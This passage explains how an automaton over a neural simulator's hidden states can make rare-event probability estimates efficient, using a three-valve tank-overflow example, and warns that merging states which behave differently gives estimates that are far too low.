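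An automaton can also make it easier to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a simulated tank overflows only if three safety valves stick one after another, each with probability 0.01. The overflow has probability one in a million, and estimating it directly with a standard error of 17% takes about 33 million runs. With an automaton that has a separate state for each number of stuck valves, 10,000 visits to each of three states give about the same precision. Reaching the third state by chance that often would take 100 million runs, but the user of a neural simulator can save the hidden state after two valves have stuck and restart from there. This method works only if the automaton separates states that behave differently. Suppose instead that a third valve is much more likely to stick after two others have. An automaton that merges "one valve stuck" with "two valves stuck" can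 then give an estimate that is far too low, and the 30,000 visits won't reveal the mistake.
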